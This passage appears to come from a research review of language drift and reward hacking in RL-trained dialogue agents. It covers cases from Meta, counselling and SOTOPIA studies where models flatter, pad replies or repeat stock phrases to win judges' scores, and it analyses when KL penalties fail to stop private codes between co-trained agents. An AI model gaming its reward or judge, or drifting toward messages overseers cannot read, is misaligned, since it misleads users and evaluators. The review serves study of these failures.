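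In a conversation, the model also imitates its own earlier replies. Suppose 60% of its replies contain a compliment when the previous reply did, and 20% when it did not. Over a long conversation, about a third of its replies will contain a compliment. If training raises those rates to 80% and 30%, the share rises to 60%.

Models can intensify their own style even without further training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studied models talking to copies of themselves. In the Gemini and GPT-4o mini conversations, the copies began by validating each other's points and ended up affirming each other in loops. The GPT-4.1 nano copies settled into a fixed template for paraphrasing. These examples come from seven selected conversations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

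An experiment with Meta's chatbot shows how a preference in the training data can become a habit in a model's replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this reward and on rewards for helpfulness and safety.

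In live tests, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% when the heart reward had no weight to 2.8% when it had the most weight. The most heavily optimised model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Reply length barely changed, because the researchers had made sure the reward model did not strongly favour long replies. Users gave 28% more hearts, so some evidently liked the warmer tone, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

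### A small judge that had the right answer

A judge can reward bad style even when it has a good reply to compare with. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to produce the next turn in everyday conversations written by people. The judge, another copy of Qwen2.5, compared the model's turn with the person's and awarded up to 1 point for matching its meaning and up to 1 for including all its information. The study trained only one model, which had no live partner.

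The reward rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model reasoned privately before replying. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting what people had written. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each version with human replies, without knowing which were which.

| Training | Average log-probability of human replies | Model's reply preferred to the human one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5 |
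| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |
| Human replies | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Human replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The annotators never preferred a reply from either judge-trained model, so the replies had become less natural, although less varied replies could also partly explain the low log-probabilities.

The models wrote overly long replies, repeated affirmations, were excessively polite and asked needless clarifying questions. Some copied recent turns word for word or put several alternative replies in brackets. These habits fit the scoring, because a longer reply is more likely to include whatever information the person gave, and a reply with several alternatives is more likely to include one with the right meaning.

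Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned new tricks. They do not report how often each trick occurred, so it is unclear whether the later ones were milder.

Training on the human replies avoided the judge altogether. In the version with reasoning, the objective was

L = E[log p(y | x, z)]

Here x is the conversation so far, z is the model's private reasoning, y is the person's reply, and E is the average over the reasoning the model produces. Reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the person's actual reply more likely, so padding earns no reward. But this method requires human replies as training data, and it teaches a model to talk like the people in the data rather than to achieve a goal.

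### A counsellor that kept saying "Okay"

A similar problem occurred with a larger model and a reward based on expert opinion. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

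Over 200 training steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a parallel experiment with short stories, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The researchers checked quality with MindEval, a test in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The average rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the reward kept rising. The rating for natural communication without formulaic phrases fell the most, from 3.29 to 2.52.

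Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties for such habits as they appear. Every five training steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies and their scores. It looks for flaws in replies that scored above average for their conversation, and can propose a penalty if it finds the same flaw in at least two conversations. Another check discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the list, and the reward becomes

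r = r_RM − 0.5 · n

where r_RM is the reward model's score and n is the number of penalties that apply. Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks two questions at once, while a plainer reply scores 0.9. With two penalties, the first reply's reward falls to 0.4, so training now favours the second. The method removes a penalty from the list once none of the replies in a training step trigger it.

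Dynalize found 20 habits to penalise in the counselling experiment. They included restating the patient's words for three or more sentences before asking a question, inserting asides between dashes, and offering a menu of topics. On average, the final model's replies showed more than four of these habits without penalties and fewer than two with them. The MindEval rating near the end of training was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without, and the rating for natural communication was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without.

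In one example, a patient under stress wrote that all they could do was pray. The model trained without penalties began "Okay, I hear you", praised prayer, listed the patient's troubles and asked whether to change the subject or keep going. The model trained with penalties said it was glad the patient had prayer and asked what they were praying for.

The count of habits may exaggerate the improvement, because the model that checked replies during training also did the counting, and the trained model could have learned to express its habits in ways the checker misses. The MindEval ratings have a similar problem, because GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and gave the ratings. But when Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations, Dynalize was still ahead at the end of training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. Ratings from psychologists would be a better test, especially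 since some of the penalised habits, such as reflecting a patient's words back, can be good counselling in moderation.

The researchers also tested whether longer conversations would solve the problem, since a reward model might score "Okay" lower if it had appeared in every earlier reply. The counsellor wrote up to four replies to a patient played by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which was not trained. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of these scores. The reward again rose while the MindEval rating eventually fell, and habits such as stacked questions returned. The rating stayed high when the researchers added penalties.

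### Role-players that judges overrate

Comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings shows how much the judge can overestimate the agents it helps to train. Several studies use SOTOPIA, an environment in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. For example, one character might want to persuade a friend to join a trip that the friend has already declined. A judge rates each character on seven scales, including a scale from 0 to 10 for progress towards its goal.

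In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. Some were between two copies of GPT-4, and others were between two copies of the model being trained. The model learned from its own conversations in a single round of self-play with filtered behaviour cloning. Its partner in the tests was always GPT-3.5. The table gives average goal ratings for 28 difficult conversations.

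| Agent | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The full training improved the model by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings, but by only 1.40 points in people's ratings. Most of this 1.06-point gap appeared when the model imitated GPT-4, so the judge may partly have favoured its own style. That can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 overrated itself by only 0.64 points.

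The model's language may still have improved overall, since people's ratings of how believable it was rose from 5.25 to 7.30 out of 10. The growing difference in goal ratings is evidence that the judge is biased, but it doesn't prove that the messages became less natural.

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) rewarded each message separately. GPT-4o rated how much each message in a finished conversation had contributed, and a reward model learned to predict these ratings from the conversation so far. The researchers then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO. The model learned from both roles in self-play, but each update used one message at a time.

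One version learned only from rewards for progress towards the goal, while another also learned from rewards for building the relationship and gaining knowledge. The extra rewards raised GPT-4o's goal rating from 7.21 to 7.81, but people's rating only from 5.80 to 5.89. The average message also grew from 52 words to 77. A model trained only by imitation averaged 37 words.

Yu and colleagues cite the longer messages as evidence that training had not reduced the model to short templates. This is reasonable, but the 25 extra words per message look like padding, because GPT-4o rated the conversations much higher than people did. Some of that difference could be chance, since people rated only 28 conversations per model, while GPT-4o's averages appear to come from 140. GPT-4o was still fairly good at telling better conversations from worse ones. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 for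 the version with all three rewards, so its main problem was rating the model too generously.

Later studies have compared these methods using judges rather than people. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the haggling method of the same name, retested the approach of Yu and colleagues against four partner models. The approach had an average goal score of 48.6%, compared with 47.4% for imitation alone, and a lower relationship score. The improvement over imitation therefore looks small when the partners vary, even with a judge doing the scoring.

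In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play every role in a live conversation. Their model scored higher than the one from Yu and colleagues, but GPT-5 provided both the training rewards and the test ratings. They call reward hacking a core challenge and propose filtering out low-quality turns.

### Why this is not a private code

Flattery and padding do not confuse new partners or outside readers, as a private code would. A frozen language model might even assign them high probability, since they resemble much of what chatbots write. A better test is to count how often the same phrase appears across unrelated conversations. Researchers can also ask people to choose between the model's reply and a human one, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

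These habits can still be language drift, and some are pragmatic drift. "Okay" normally acknowledges what someone has said, but if a model starts most of its replies with it, the word no longer shows that the model has taken anything in. The same is true of praise if the model gives it regardless of what its partner said.

The counselling and Meta experiments trained only one speaker. The self-play studies trained both, but none compares training under the same judge with and without a learning partner. Joint training could make the problem worse. If the judge rewards a warm relationship, a partner that learns to welcome flattery would make flattery more rewarding. The customer in the shared-reward sales calls similarly had a reason to accept any pitch.

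### Would better judges solve the problem?

A stronger judge probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The tricks that Gandhi and colleagues found worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but their model had never trained against Claude, so it had no chance to find tricks that worked on Claude. Claude's ratings of style also correlated only modestly with people's (0.35, compared with more than 0.5 for meaning and completeness), which makes it poorly suited to preventing drift in style.

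Using a judge much weaker than the model it scores is particularly risky. The mathematics solver, for example, wrote its judge's approval itself. But strong judges have had problems too, as when GPT-4 overrated models much less capable than itself.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues argued that their model had not learned to exploit GPT-4o, because its scores also rose with four other judges and with several conversation partners. But all five judges rated the version trained with all three rewards 0.56 to 0.90 points above the goal-only version, while people's ratings of the two versions differed by only 0.09.

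Combining rewards for different qualities has limits too. The Meta model kept writing "bye" despite separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Reducing the weight of the biased heart reward by two thirds avoided the worst of the drift here. Hearts still rose by 9.7%, and Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes, although 2.0% of replies contained "bye".

Another option is to correct the judge after discovering its biases. Baldo and colleagues had trained their reward model on about 30,000 examples, and they added about 15,000 more that showed the counsellor's bad habits. When they trained the counsellor again, it mostly learned different ways to exploit the reward model. The added examples barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. New exploits are rare until a model is trained to maximise the reward, so a fixed test can contain too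 few examples to detect them.

Rules that check the outcome can reveal failures that a judge misses. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) tested models on 240 social tasks with a frozen partner. A judge gave GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol almost identical goal ratings, 9.61 and 9.63 out of 10. But when success required a feasible outcome and honest conduct, Luna succeeded in 52% of tasks and Sol in 76%. Rules determined feasibility, but a judge still assessed honesty.

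Judges sometimes notice such differences. In *SocialGym* (2026), a judge rated players on six social qualities in games with verifiable scores. The player with the higher score also received the higher rating in about 81% of comparisons. But the judge could see the results in the transcript, which made its task easier. A judge that ranks ordinary models well may also misjudge a model trained to raise the rating that judge gives it.

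Rule-based rewards remove the incentive to flatter a judge, but they do not reward natural language. The CaSiNo negotiators, for example, became much politer even though their reward depended only on the outcome. A rule cannot easily measure whether a counsellor was tactful or a conversation was pleasant, so researchers still need people to check the judge on these qualities.

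## Do pretraining and KL penalties prevent drift?

Pretraining and KL penalties make language drift less likely, but neither rules it out. They work well against gibberish and unfamiliar codes, but much less well against ordinary words used in new ways. It is unclear how much a KL penalty helps beyond pretraining, because almost no joint-training study has varied the penalty's strength and measured the effect on language.

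### Two separate defences

Pretraining limits drift by making odd messages rare, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes. Suppose a model uses a certain code in one of every 1,000 conversations, and training samples 64 conversations per update. The code then appears about once every 16 updates. If the model uses it once in a million conversations, it appears about once every 16,000 updates, which is more than most training runs have. Even when the code appears, it is reinforced only if the partner happens to respond usefully.

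Pretraining protects against drift without an extra term in the objective, but it fails when the model drifts toward something it already does fairly often. For example, the crewmates in Among Us only had to end their turns early to stay silent.

The KL penalty matters once a model has produced an odd message and received a good reward for it. For the message to become more common, its extra reward must then outweigh the added penalty.

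### How much extra reward a code needs

The formula given earlier for the best possible model under the penalised objective follows from a short derivation. Start by defining the distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all possible messages, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β · log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · log Z

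Substituting this for the reward in J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest at π*.

Suppose the reference model writes a coded message with probability 0.001, and all its other messages earn the same reward as each other. If the code earns Δ more than they do, its share at the optimum is

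0.001 · exp(Δ/β) / (0.001 · exp(Δ/β) + 0.999)

| Extra reward (Δ) | β | Factor exp(Δ/β) | Share of messages in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling the extra reward Δ. The code makes up half of all messages when Δ is β · log 999, or about 6.9β. That is 0.14 when β is 0.02 and 0.28 when β is 0.04.

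In joint training, the extra reward also depends on how well the partner knows the code. A partner that has never seen the code will probably misread it, so at first the code earns less than English. If it earns 0.1 less and β is 0.02, its share of messages falls to about 7 in a million, and the partner gets almost no practice. But if the partner has learned enough for the code to earn 0.1 more than English, the share is 13%, which gives the partner plenty of practice. If that practice raises the extra reward to 0.2, the share jumps to 96%. The same penalty can therefore keep a code rare or let it become dominant, depending on whether the partner learns it well enough early on for it to earn more than English.

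GRPO complicates these figures because it divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, s. This has the same effect as multiplying β by s. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a β of 0.02 acts like 0.06 on the original scale. If nearly all conversations succeed and the standard deviation is 0.01, the same β acts like 0.0002. So the penalty can become very weak late in training, when the remaining differences in reward are small enough to come from quirks of wording.

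### What the penalty misses

The KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish. Suppose a model picks each token of a 20-token message at random from 1,000 candidates, and the reference model gives each candidate a probability of one in a million. The log ratio is 6.9 per token and 138 for the message. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Sarkar and colleagues settled on in Among Us, the penalty for the message is 6.9 points, while a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1.

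Nothing in that game rewarded random tokens, yet the models wrote them when the penalty was too weak. This suggests that the penalty both outweighs the benefits of a code and counteracts the accidental changes in wording that come from training on noisy rewards.

Silence incurs a much smaller KL penalty than gibberish. If the reference model leaves its turn blank 2% of the time, always doing so gives a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9, per turn. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for two silent turns is about 0.4 points. Since a win is worth 2 points more than a loss, silence increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. A much higher coefficient might have prevented this, but it would also have made it harder to learn to accuse the imposter. Freezing one crewmate made silence less useful without changing the penalty.

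Swapping two common words can incur an even smaller KL penalty. In the earlier example of a negotiator that swaps "hat" and "ball", a frozen model that could not see the item values rated the swapped sentence 75% as likely as the original. With β at 0.02, an extra reward of 0.006 would make the two sentences equally common. A reference model in training normally sees the same prompt as the negotiator, including the values. If seeing the values makes each swapped noun ten times less likely than the correct one, the required extra reward rises to about 0.09, which is still small in a game where a share is often worth 6 points or more.

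Flattery also incurs only a small KL penalty. If the reference model opens 5% of its replies with a compliment, the trained model can do so every time with a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats, per reply. With β at 0.02, that is a penalty of 0.06 points. The rest of the reply adds nothing to the penalty if it is what the reference model would write after a compliment. A judge that gives higher scores to replies with compliments could easily add more than 0.06 to the score.

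In a long conversation, the trained model can also drift from the reference model by a small amount on each of many tokens. If its log-probability exceeds the reference model's by an average of 0.02 per token, the total over 300 tokens is 6. Making a single word certain when the reference model gave it a probability of one in 400 adds about the same amount. With β at 0.02, the penalty is 0.12 points in both cases. A reader might notice the unusual word, but many slight shifts towards agreement or stock phrasing would be harder to spot.

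### Why reinforcement learning may stay close to its starting point

The best evidence that pretraining restrains drift without a penalty comes from research on forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

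One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in mathematics. Forgetting was closely related to the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

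To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two learned from the model's own answers and two from answers from other sources, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the original model, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. One of these methods only imitated the model's correct answers, much as filtered behaviour cloning does.

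Suppose 39% of a model's messages are in plain English and succeed, 1% are in code and succeed, and 60% fail. If training keeps only the successes, the resulting model writes 97.5% of its messages in plain English and 2.5% in code. Its KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. A model that always used the code would earn the same reward, but its divergence would be log 100, or 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training of this kind converges to the fully successful model with the smallest divergence from its starting point.

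Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance from the original model, while Sullivan and Koller, who proved that supervised training limits drift and that RLVR does not, measured distance from human language. Both results can be true even though they seem to contradict each other, because fine-tuning on human dialogues can move a model far from where it started while bringing it closer to how people write. Sullivan and Koller also studied how far a model could drift without losing reward, rather than how far it usually drifts in training.

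Several negotiation models fit the more optimistic view. Liao and colleagues' GPT-3.5 models and the Qwen3 buyer that learned to open with low offers were trained without a KL penalty, but they still wrote readable English and did better with unfamiliar partners. This suggests that pretraining alone provides considerable protection against drift.

However, the theorem in *RL's Razor* assumes that each output simply succeeds or fails, and that the rule for success never changes. In a negotiation, a code might succeed slightly more often than English, and the partner might still be learning it. Suppose English succeeds 90% of the time and the code 95%, and each round of training keeps only the successful conversations. The odds that the model uses the code then rise by about 5.6% per round. If the model starts by using the code in one of every 1,000 messages, the code is only 1.7 times as common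 after ten rounds, but makes up half of all messages after about 128. The model's language could therefore look stable in a short experiment even if it would drift in a longer one.

The benchmarks are also a poor test of conversation. They measure abilities such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions, so a model could keep its scores while opening every message with the same phrase. Shenfeld and colleagues studied models that worked alone, and note that the link between divergence and forgetting is unknown for the largest models.

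### Drift despite a penalty

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* provides the clearest evidence that a fixed KL coefficient does not determine how far a model moves. The researchers trained all the Gemma 4 sellers against frozen buyers with a coefficient of 0.04, but varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

Tripling the learning rate raised the 31-billion-parameter seller's measured KL divergence from 0.027 to 0.437 after 56 updates. The optimum of the penalised objective does not depend on the learning rate, so at least one of these runs must have been far from it. The size and number of updates can affect drift as much as β.

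The worst language came from a seller with 2.3 billion parameters, trained at ten times the usual learning rate. In 91.6% of its turns, the message to the buyer included a fragment of the code meant for the game's software. It opened 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", up from 16.1% before training. Over 1,152 negotiations, it sent 131 unfilled placeholders, such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]".

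This seller's score nevertheless rose by 0.050 on average. All of the gain came from negotiations with a GPT model, where its score rose by 0.112. Its score did not change detectably against Claude Sonnet 5. The training buyers were also GPT models, so the seller may have learned habits that GPT models in particular tolerate.

Yet its KL divergence was 0.313, lower than the larger seller's 0.437, even though the larger seller leaked no code and closed every deal. The larger seller did become more repetitive, beginning 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4% for a version trained for longer at the usual learning rate. When selling cars, a task it was not trained on, it opened by speaking as the buyer in 78.1% of games, up from 27.3% before training, although the program that counted these openings was unreliable.

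The comparison shows that a seller with a lower divergence can write much worse messages. It does not show that divergence is useless as a warning, because it involves two different models and one training run for each. The researchers concluded that it was better to judge each seller by its behaviour.

Joint training has also produced problems under a KL penalty. The partner gap and the repeated templates that Wang and colleagues found both appeared despite a KL coefficient of 0.02.

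A stronger penalty may not prevent shortcuts either. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) co-trained Qwen3 models to play an assistant and a user who resists persuasion. They updated one model while freezing the other, then switched, with KL coefficients of 0.05 to 0.10. The penalty discouraged each model from diverging from a copy already trained to imitate dialogues, so it preserved the style of those dialogues rather than that of the original Qwen3.

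In emotional support conversations with difficult simulated users, the 0.6-billion-parameter assistant succeeded 32.3% of the time after imitation and 100% after co-training. The average conversation shrank from 7.3 turns to 1.65. That is very quick for comforting a difficult user, so the assistant may have found phrases that the simulated user accepts too readily. The test may also just be easy to pass, since a simpler method reached 99.0%. In either case, the KL penalty allowed a very large change in behaviour.

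### Why some researchers relax the penalty

A penalty that prevents odd messages can also prevent useful new behaviour. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this problem with a small GPT-2 model. They taught it to add numbers of up to seven digits step by step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. The model mostly failed at a few "critical tokens", where it had to treat a number as longer than any it had seen before.

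The pretrained model was unusually unsure at these points. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty for each token by

((H_max − H) / H_max)^k

Here H is the entropy of the pretrained model's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. H_max is the highest possible entropy, and k controls how strongly uncertainty reduces the penalty. If a model with 16 possible tokens gives two of them a probability of 0.5 each, 1 − H/H_max is 0.75. With k at 10, the penalty for that token falls to about 6% of its full size. A token predicted with certainty keeps its full penalty.

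The model learned eight-digit addition much better with this change. Under the ordinary penalty, its probability of choosing the right critical token often fell back towards its original level.

In conversation, though, a pretrained model is also unsure when there are many good ways to say something. It might be equally likely to open with "Hello there" or "Hi", so this method would barely penalize agents for turning the choice of greeting into a private signal. The method would still mostly protect grammar, because a model is usually more certain about which words can complete a sentence. It was designed for arithmetic, and in joint training it could leave pragmatic drift almost unpenalized.

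Others have dropped the KL penalty altogether. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to ask clarifying questions, without the penalty so that the model can adapt more freely to a new format and reward. It reports stable training and faster convergence. In one version, the model also judged the quality of its own questions. Self-judging without a penalty seems risky, since nothing in the objective would then discourage the model from drifting towards a style it happens to rate highly.

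Removing the KL penalty often makes little difference to accuracy when a model works alone. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO with its usual penalty averaged 53.4% accuracy on reasoning problems and 763 tokens per answer, compared with 54.0% and 779 tokens without it. The effect on length was larger in *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which covers translation. Without a penalty, responses first became shorter and then tended to grow, although most of the improvement in translation came before they grew.

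These results explain why the practice is attractive, but accuracy and length are weak evidence of whether a partner and an outsider would understand a message in the same way. A model that works alone also has no partner with which to develop a code.

### Penalties and other constraints in joint training

The table compares eight studies that updated the models on both sides.

| Study | Algorithm | KL coefficient | Other constraints | Observed change |
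|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, Deal or No Deal | Filtered behaviour cloning | None | Ten rounds | Shorter or longer dialogues, depending on the reward; a reversed way of filling in the form under strict competition |
| Chen and colleagues, shared problem-solving | Filtered behaviour cloning and DPO | No separate term | Reward for text the original model finds likely | Much shorter, clipped messages |
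| Cheng and colleagues, Adversarial Taboo | Training on winners' messages | 0.2 | Ordinary instruction data | Shorter messages, some repetition |
| Sarkar and colleagues, Among Us | PPO | 0.05 | One frozen crewmate; practice in predicting observations | Clearer accusations, often with invented evidence |
| Piche and colleagues, Trust-and-Split | GRPO | 0.001 | One short message per round | Honest messages but greedy requests |
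| Wang and colleagues, Deal or No Deal | GRPO | 0.02 | Earlier partners | More deals with the training partner than with copies |
| Liu and colleagues, persuasion and support | GRPO | 0.05 to 0.10 | Alternating updates; reward for rational users | Higher success, shorter conversations |
| DEPT, Don't Say It and bargaining | Self-play with adjusted rewards | None | Extra weight on rare outcomes | More varied messages than with other self-play methods |

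The penalties cannot be ranked by their coefficients, because the rewards have different scales and the reference models differ. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used a coefficient β of 0.2 but replaced the reference model at the start of each epoch. If every epoch reached its optimum under the same reward r, three epochs would multiply a message's probability under the original reference model by exp(3r/β) before normalisation. A single epoch with a coefficient of 0.067 would have the same effect.

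The other constraints make it even harder to isolate the penalty's effect. A frozen crewmate discourages a private convention even if the KL penalty does nothing, and a limit on message length restricts what a code can look like. Training only a small set of weights may also limit drift. *Playpen* (2025), which used a KL coefficient of 0.04 on Taboo and other dialogue games, trained only small add-on matrices in the attention layers of a Llama 3.1 model.

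Only one joint-training study in the table, by Sarkar and colleagues, describes how changing the KL coefficient affected the language, and it reports no measurements of language at different settings. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty and found that the penalty prevented only part of the loss in human understanding, but they used small networks.

A direct test would train the same pair of models with the KL penalty weight β set to 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1, using several random seeds for each. It would repeat every run with one partner frozen, then compare how well people understand the messages at equal task scores. If people understood them equally well at every β, pretraining would probably be enough for that task. If understanding fell only at low β, the penalty would be preventing drift. If it fell even at high β, but only when both partners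 were learning, developers would need other safeguards, such as training with a wider range of partners.

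## Is drift confined to small models?

Large models drift too, though most of what they write to people is still readable. Their strangest text comes from their private reasoning, which no partner has to understand. The effect of size is hard to separate from other causes because developers tend to train larger models for longer and on harder tasks.

### The case that large models resist drift

The negotiation agents that Lewis and colleagues trained had learned all their English from a few thousand conversations, so their English was limited before any drift began. Pretrained language models are already fluent when they start training together, so a private code has to work better than their existing language to replace it.

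Liao and colleagues suggested that better language models might withstand self-play, but they did not compare drift in models of different sizes. They tried two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but both scored points too rarely to improve even in the first round. They also acknowledged that ten rounds may have been too few, in which case a large model could also drift in a longer run.

In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning kept models close to where they started, which gives some indirect support to the claim that drift is confined to small models. Other results count against it. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the solver that learned to write its judge's praise was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. Wang and colleagues co-trained two pairs of negotiators, and only the larger pair agreed more often with each other than with their own copies. However, one pair of each size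 is too few to show a trend.

### What Sullivan and Koller proved

Sullivan and Koller argue instead that a model drifts when it has to learn something new, and that the most advanced models drift because developers train them on problems they cannot yet solve. They ask when a model develops new but coherent language, and they exclude reward hacking, such as repeating one word to get a high score from a judge.

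They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here x is a prompt, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response, and E is the average over prompts that people write. The divergence is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write. The reward is the average probability of the right answer, and a training run is any sequence of model versions in which the reward never falls.

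The proof of the first theorem, that RLVR sets no limit on drift, uses a hypothetical model that always reasons in the words people are least likely to use and then gives the right answer. The proof mixes this model with the original one and gradually increases the hypothetical model's share. The reward never falls below its starting value, but ordinary reasoning becomes vanishingly rare, so the divergence grows without limit. Actual training need not follow this path.

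The second theorem limits how far supervised training can move a model from human language, provided the training examples overlap with human language. A model that predicts those examples at least as well as it did at the start cannot make them vanishingly rare in its output. The limit can be very loose because it grows with the largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often the training data contains it. If that ratio is 1,000 and the model starts with a divergence of 2 from the data, the part of the limit that depends on these two numbers is 2,000.

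The third theorem links drift to reward. It starts with the model that earns the highest reward within some limit on drift. Mixing in a little of a perfect model, which always gives the right answer, raises the reward. Since no model within the limit can earn more than the first, the mixture must exceed the limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot restrict drift without restricting performance.

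### Why high reward does not require unreadable text

The third theorem depends on a measure that counts certainty as drift. Suppose 80% of people answer a question with "The answer is 144", which is right, and 20% with "The answer is 124". A model always writes one of these two sentences.

| Probability of the right answer | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 0.999999 | 2.26 |
| 0.999999999999 | 5.03 |

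The model's measured drift rises towards infinity as it becomes more certain of the right answer, even though every sentence it writes is plain English. Measured drift also rises towards infinity if people use two good phrasings equally often and the model settles on one.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem people struggle to solve, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so if a model wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words must have changed their meaning. But the model could instead write correct reasoning that people rarely produce and can still follow, as they can follow a new proof.

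Adding a KL penalty also puts a finite limit on the optimal model's drift, which would otherwise be unlimited. With a reward between 0 and 1, the model that maximises the penalised objective gives every text at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference model, so its drift can exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β. When β is 0.04, this limit is 25, which is too loose to guarantee readable text because it still allows an ordinary response to become about 72 billion times rarer.

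### Three small models learn grade-school maths

Sullivan and Koller also ran an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with written solutions. They used three base models, trained only to continue text: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They chose weak models so that easy problems could stand in for the hard ones that advanced models face.

They trained each model without a partner, either by imitating the written solutions or with a variant of GRPO that rewarded only the right answer. They list no KL penalty among their settings. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and training method, for a total of 30 runs.

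To test whether other models could follow the reasoning, the researchers cut each solution off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-following models then guessed which answer the solution was leading to. They did not see the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

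In the table, "Before" counts problems the model solved with either its first or last answer. The last three columns give the area between the readers' success curves after reinforcement learning and after supervised training. A negative number means reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning.

| Model | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised training (%) | Outside readers | Outside readers, similar accuracy | Readers from other seeds |
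|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

Differences in skill do not explain the results for Llama and Gemma, because the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. The models also used their written solutions to reach their answers. When the researchers replaced a solution with one to a different problem, the model's original answer became much less likely, by 0.69 on average in one Llama run.

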